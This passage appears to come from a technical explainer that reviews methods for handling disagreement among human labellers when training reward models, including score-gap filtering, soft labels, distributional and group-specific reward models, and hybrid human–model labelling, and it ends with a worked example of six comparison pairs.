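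With few labels per pair, a strict filter also keeps many pairs it should remove. If 55% of pairs are toss-ups, keeping only the pairs on which all three labellers agree leaves 59% of the data, and 23% of the remaining pairs are toss-ups. The reward model then learns from these chance agreements as if the preferences were certain.

#### Filtering by score gap

Lin and colleagues filtered the data without collecting more labels. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used each reward model to train an assistant, and GPT-4 compared each assistant's answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The table shows the assistants' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for the best-performing subset sizes.

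| Assistant | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept in the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The improvement is large, though picking the best subset size after seeing the results exaggerates it. GPT-4 may also have favoured the filtered models. It was more consistent on pairs with larger gaps when the team had it judge 512 pairs 12 times each, so the filter tends to keep pairs that GPT-4 judges consistently. The filtered reward models were more confident than the others but picked the human-preferred answer about equally often. The researchers think that filtering too hard teaches an oversimplified preference, since results generally worsened when they kept less than half the data.

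They conclude that training pairs should have large and consistent differences in quality. Their filter both raises the average difference and reduces its variation, so the experiment can't show which change matters.

The mathematical argument for the filter is weaker than the experiment. The argument compares the loss from a single label with the loss from the true split of opinion. If a share $p$ of people prefer the labelled winner and the model's score gap is $d$, the two losses differ by $(1-p)\,|d|$. For an evenly divided pair that the model correctly scores as equal, $d$ is 0 and the two losses are the same. But the derivation averages $1-p$ and $|d|$ separately, as if a pair's score gap were unrelated to how people vote. This leads to the conclusion that close pairs are harmful.

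In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small gap didn't identify the pairs that divided labellers, so this method also doesn't filter out human disagreement. Because it ignores the gap's direction, it keeps a mislabelled pair if the model strongly prefers the answer marked as the loser.

### Soft labels and margins

A soft label preserves the split between labellers, so a three-to-two vote becomes a target of 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.405. Using this target assumes that the labellers resemble the assistant's users and that their votes reflect real preferences.

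*ResponseRank* ignored ties, which made up 26% of the labels in the MultiPref data it used. Ignoring ties makes one vote for A and three ties look like unanimous support for A. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives A a more sensible 62.5% support.

The main sign that soft labels are failing is that the model has low confidence on pairs where labellers agree. This happened when Zhang's team trained on every vote, which is equivalent to using soft labels.

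Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper method for datasets with one human label per pair. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin:

$$m = \frac{|v - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here $v$ is the number of votes for one of the answers and $n$ is the total. A ten-to-zero vote gives a margin $m$ of 1, seven to three gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d - m)$, where $d$ is the score of the answer the human chose minus the score of the other. When $d = 1$, the loss pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.50 for a unanimous pair and 0.27 for an evenly divided pair.

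With a soft label of 70%, training stops widening the score gap between the two responses at 0.85, but with a margin it never stops. Even a margin of 0 leaves the ordinary loss, which keeps widening the gap in favour of the response the one human chose. The formula also doesn't account for which response the model's votes support, so if all ten go against the human label, the margin is 1 and training pushes harder towards the human's choice.

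The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. For each pair, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. On the 106 prompts with several right answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 prompts with one right answer, it barely changed (0.802 to 0.799). The correlation rose where it should, but the test is small and uses estimates rather than votes from a real population. Ten samples from one model also may not vary the way ten people do.

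### The same ratings combined in five ways

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement between raters affect the finished model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to use a five-point scale to rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, with an average of 3.1 raters per answer. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers for toxicity.

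| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. But the full-agreement version may have done poorly simply because it had less data. Raters disagreed about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so that version can have contained only about 260.

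The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative. Averaging erases the record of who disagreed, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the benefit came from using everyone's ratings, including how strongly they felt, and not from preserving separate points of view. In another test, reducing the five-point scale to two options weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents its raters better, since a model that followed only the strictest raters could be less toxic too.

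### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

With a single score per answer, a reward model can't distinguish a pair nobody cares about from one that splits people into two camps. Zhang and colleagues had their model predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores then has a mean of $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and a variance of

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

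The correlation $\rho$ is higher when more labellers call the pair a tie, because people tend to judge similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each outcome to the labellers' votes.

Suppose two pairs of answers both have a mean difference of 0. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call the pair a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer one answer and another 23% the other.

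The researchers used AUROC to measure how well several models recognised divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
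| Single score, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Probability of each 1–5 rating | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best improvement in AUROC is about 0.16, but part of that is because the single-score models did worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. If the model's scores for both kinds of pair followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 20% of agreed pairs would catch only 38% of divided ones. That is accurate enough for choosing pairs for extra labels, but not for deleting pairs automatically. A developer can check the predictions by collecting new votes on some flagged and unflagged pairs.

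*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts how likely an answer is to get each rating on a scale. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A distribution can have two peaks, for example when half the labellers would rate a joke very low and half very high.

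The researchers argue that their model can therefore capture disagreement. They report accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but a model can choose winners accurately without having the right peaks. Their own analysis of the training objective shows that each comparison pushes the winner's ratings towards the top of the scale and the loser's towards the bottom, so no single comparison trains the model to form two peaks.

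### Separate models for groups or individuals

If a developer knows who gave each label, a model can predict how particular labellers would rate an example. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the toxicity of online comments. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws labellers who fit the description and combines their predicted ratings.

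The team asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The share of non-White people in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and using the juries changed 14% of the decisions. The model's average error was 0.62 on individual ratings and 0.27 on combined labels, compared with 1.05 and 0.41 for a model that learned only combined labels. Modelling individual labellers can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer who wants only one verdict. But these were ratings of short comments, and chat comparisons vary far more in subject and length.

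Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, form groups from the votes themselves. An algorithm fits several reward models, each for people with similar preferences. The assistant then learns to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model, and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies. The researchers also prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward model fits a group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the labellers shrinks. All else equal, it is nine times as high for a group with 10% of the labellers as for one with 90%.

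Protecting the worst-off group can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose 95% of people value answer A at 1.0 and B at 0.3, while the other 5% value them at 0.2 and 0.35. The max-min rule chooses B, because its lowest value is 0.3 and A's is 0.2. Compared with A, this gives the small group 0.15 more and everyone else 0.7 less. The rule is also hard to apply because comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's scores. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the group's predicted choices. The developer therefore can't tell from the votes which group is worst off, and has to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

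Demographic groups may also be too broad. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups and found small but consistent effects. For example, models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. But Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups they compared, so a group model still averages over a lot of disagreement. If it predicts the group's members no better than a shared model, splitting the labels by group isn't helping. Modelling individuals avoids this problem but takes many labels from each person, and each participant in this study rated only five answers.

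### Clearer written criteria

Clearer instructions remove some disagreement between labellers. Wang's team, for example, clarified how to rate helpfulness when a request was unclear and whether coherence included earlier turns. But agreement in HelpSteer2 rose partly because of filtering, so the rise doesn't show how much the instructions helped.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same labellers check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and used each set to improve a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

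| What the labellers had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also the task type and criteria written for that prompt | 72.1 |
| Also a full protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the labellers checked them, the three sets gave results within 0.6 points of one another, so the extra 0.7 points from written criteria could be mostly chance. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to attribute to chance. The protocol required a web search for factual claims and a test run for code. It probably helped most by catching errors, but labellers can't use a web search to decide which of two poems is better.

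Criteria can also raise agreement by making labellers apply a rule they don't believe in. If they agree that short answers are better but users keep asking the assistant to elaborate, the rule is wrong. Asking labellers separately which answer they personally prefer would reveal this earlier.

### Comparisons made by a model

Language models can compare answers at almost any scale and give the same verdict nearly every time. But Liu and colleagues found that filtering comparisons with language models alone raised their reward model's score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples with human labels added 0.9 points to the model-only result. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models trained on machine labels consistently did worse than those trained on human ones.

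These judges were weaker than today's models, so the gap may have narrowed for errors that a stronger model can detect. A stronger model may still be unable to predict what a divided public wants. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref's divided pairs (73.8%) as on its agreed pairs (73.1%). On 21 WildBench prompts where answers either complied or refused, the benchmark's judge favoured compliance every time. Such a judge's verdicts are consistent but reflect a policy that the developer may never have chosen.

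#### Sending hard cases to people

A developer can let a model label most pairs and save people for the rest. In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), *RLTHF*, the procedure is:

1. A language model labels every pair using a short description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. Pairs on which the reward model strongly agrees with the label go into the next round of training.
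4. Pairs on which it strongly disagrees have their labels reversed automatically.
5. People label pairs from the uncertain region between them, and the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, this approach matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the human labels contain mistakes.

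The method assumes that the reward model can pick out the language model's mistakes as unusual. If the language model consistently favours long answers, the reward model will learn the same preference and score those pairs with high confidence, so no person will review them. The team checks a sample of the confident pairs, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. A larger random sample would be a better safeguard. The automatic reversals may also flip labels that reflect a minority preference, because these can look just like mistakes when they conflict with the dominant pattern.

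### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods start from a choice between answers, but a labeller who picks one may have found both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

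Chua and colleagues give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others would say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Forcing a choice between the two dates makes one of them look wrong.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice hides. It doesn't show that people agree on which runners-up are acceptable, and the team didn't train a reward model to see what difference this makes. A developer could learn more by asking labellers which answer they prefer and then whether the other is also acceptable.

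### One policy or several views

The case for one consistent policy is strongest for refusals. An assistant can't both refuse a request and carry it out, so somebody has to decide. With a written rule, users can predict the decision, critics can argue with it, and reviewers can check labels against the rule. A vote among labellers depends on whom the company happened to hire. The drawback of a rule is that a small group of developers writes it, and Ali and colleagues warn that this can exclude people whose values the group doesn't share.

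Researchers who want assistants to reflect several views distinguish three forms of pluralism, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls distributional, Overton and steerable. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable answers, and a steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request.

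The three forms suit different prompts. If labellers split 60–40 over how long an answer should be, reproducing that split would give many users the wrong length at random, so it is better to choose a default and let users ask for something else. For the date of Malaysia's independence, an answer that explains both dates works for everyone. It makes sense to store the individual votes under any policy, because a developer can turn them into majority labels at any time but can't recover them from a majority label.

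### Six comparisons worked through

Suppose five labellers judge three factual pairs and three creative ones. In the soft-label gap below, a tie counts as half a vote for each answer. The filter keeps pairs on which at least four labellers chose the same answer.

| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | Votes, A–B | Soft-label gap | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital of Australia | Canberra | Sydney | 5–0 | As large as training allows | Keep |
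| 2. Why seasons change | Plain and correct | Fluent and wrong | 2–3 | −0.41 | Drop |
| 3. How vaccines work | Correct, 50 words | Correct, 300 words | 3–2 | 0.41 | Drop |
| 4. A wedding toast | Funny | Sentimental | 3–2 | 0.41 | Drop |
| 5. A 14-line poem | 14 lines | 11 lines | 4–1 | 1.39 | Keep |
| 6. A bakery slogan | A pun | The same pun, reworded | 1–1, three ties | 0 | Drop |

Majority voting trains the model towards the wrong answer on pair 2, and more votes won't help if most labellers mistakenly prefer the fluent answer. Soft labels weaken this effect but still favour the wrong answer. The filter avoids the problem but leaves only the two easiest pairs.

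Pairs 2, 3 and 4 all split three to two, although pair 2 involves a mistake, pair 3 a preference about length and pair 4 a matter of taste. The team can't distinguish these cases by the votes alone, so someone has to read the answers.

Pairs 1 and 5 can keep their majority labels, and a model could have labelled both, since anyone can look up a capital and a program can count lines. A person with a reliable source should check pair 2, and that person's verdict should replace the vote. For pair 3, the team needs a rule on length, such as answering briefly unless the user asks for detail, and should apply it to every similar pair.

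The team should keep all five votes on pair 4 and record who cast them. If the same people choose the funny answer on other prompts, the team has found a stable difference in taste, and might train the assistant to ask which tone the user wants. Pair 6 is of little use for training as it stands, so the team should replace one slogan with one based on a different idea and ask the labellers again.
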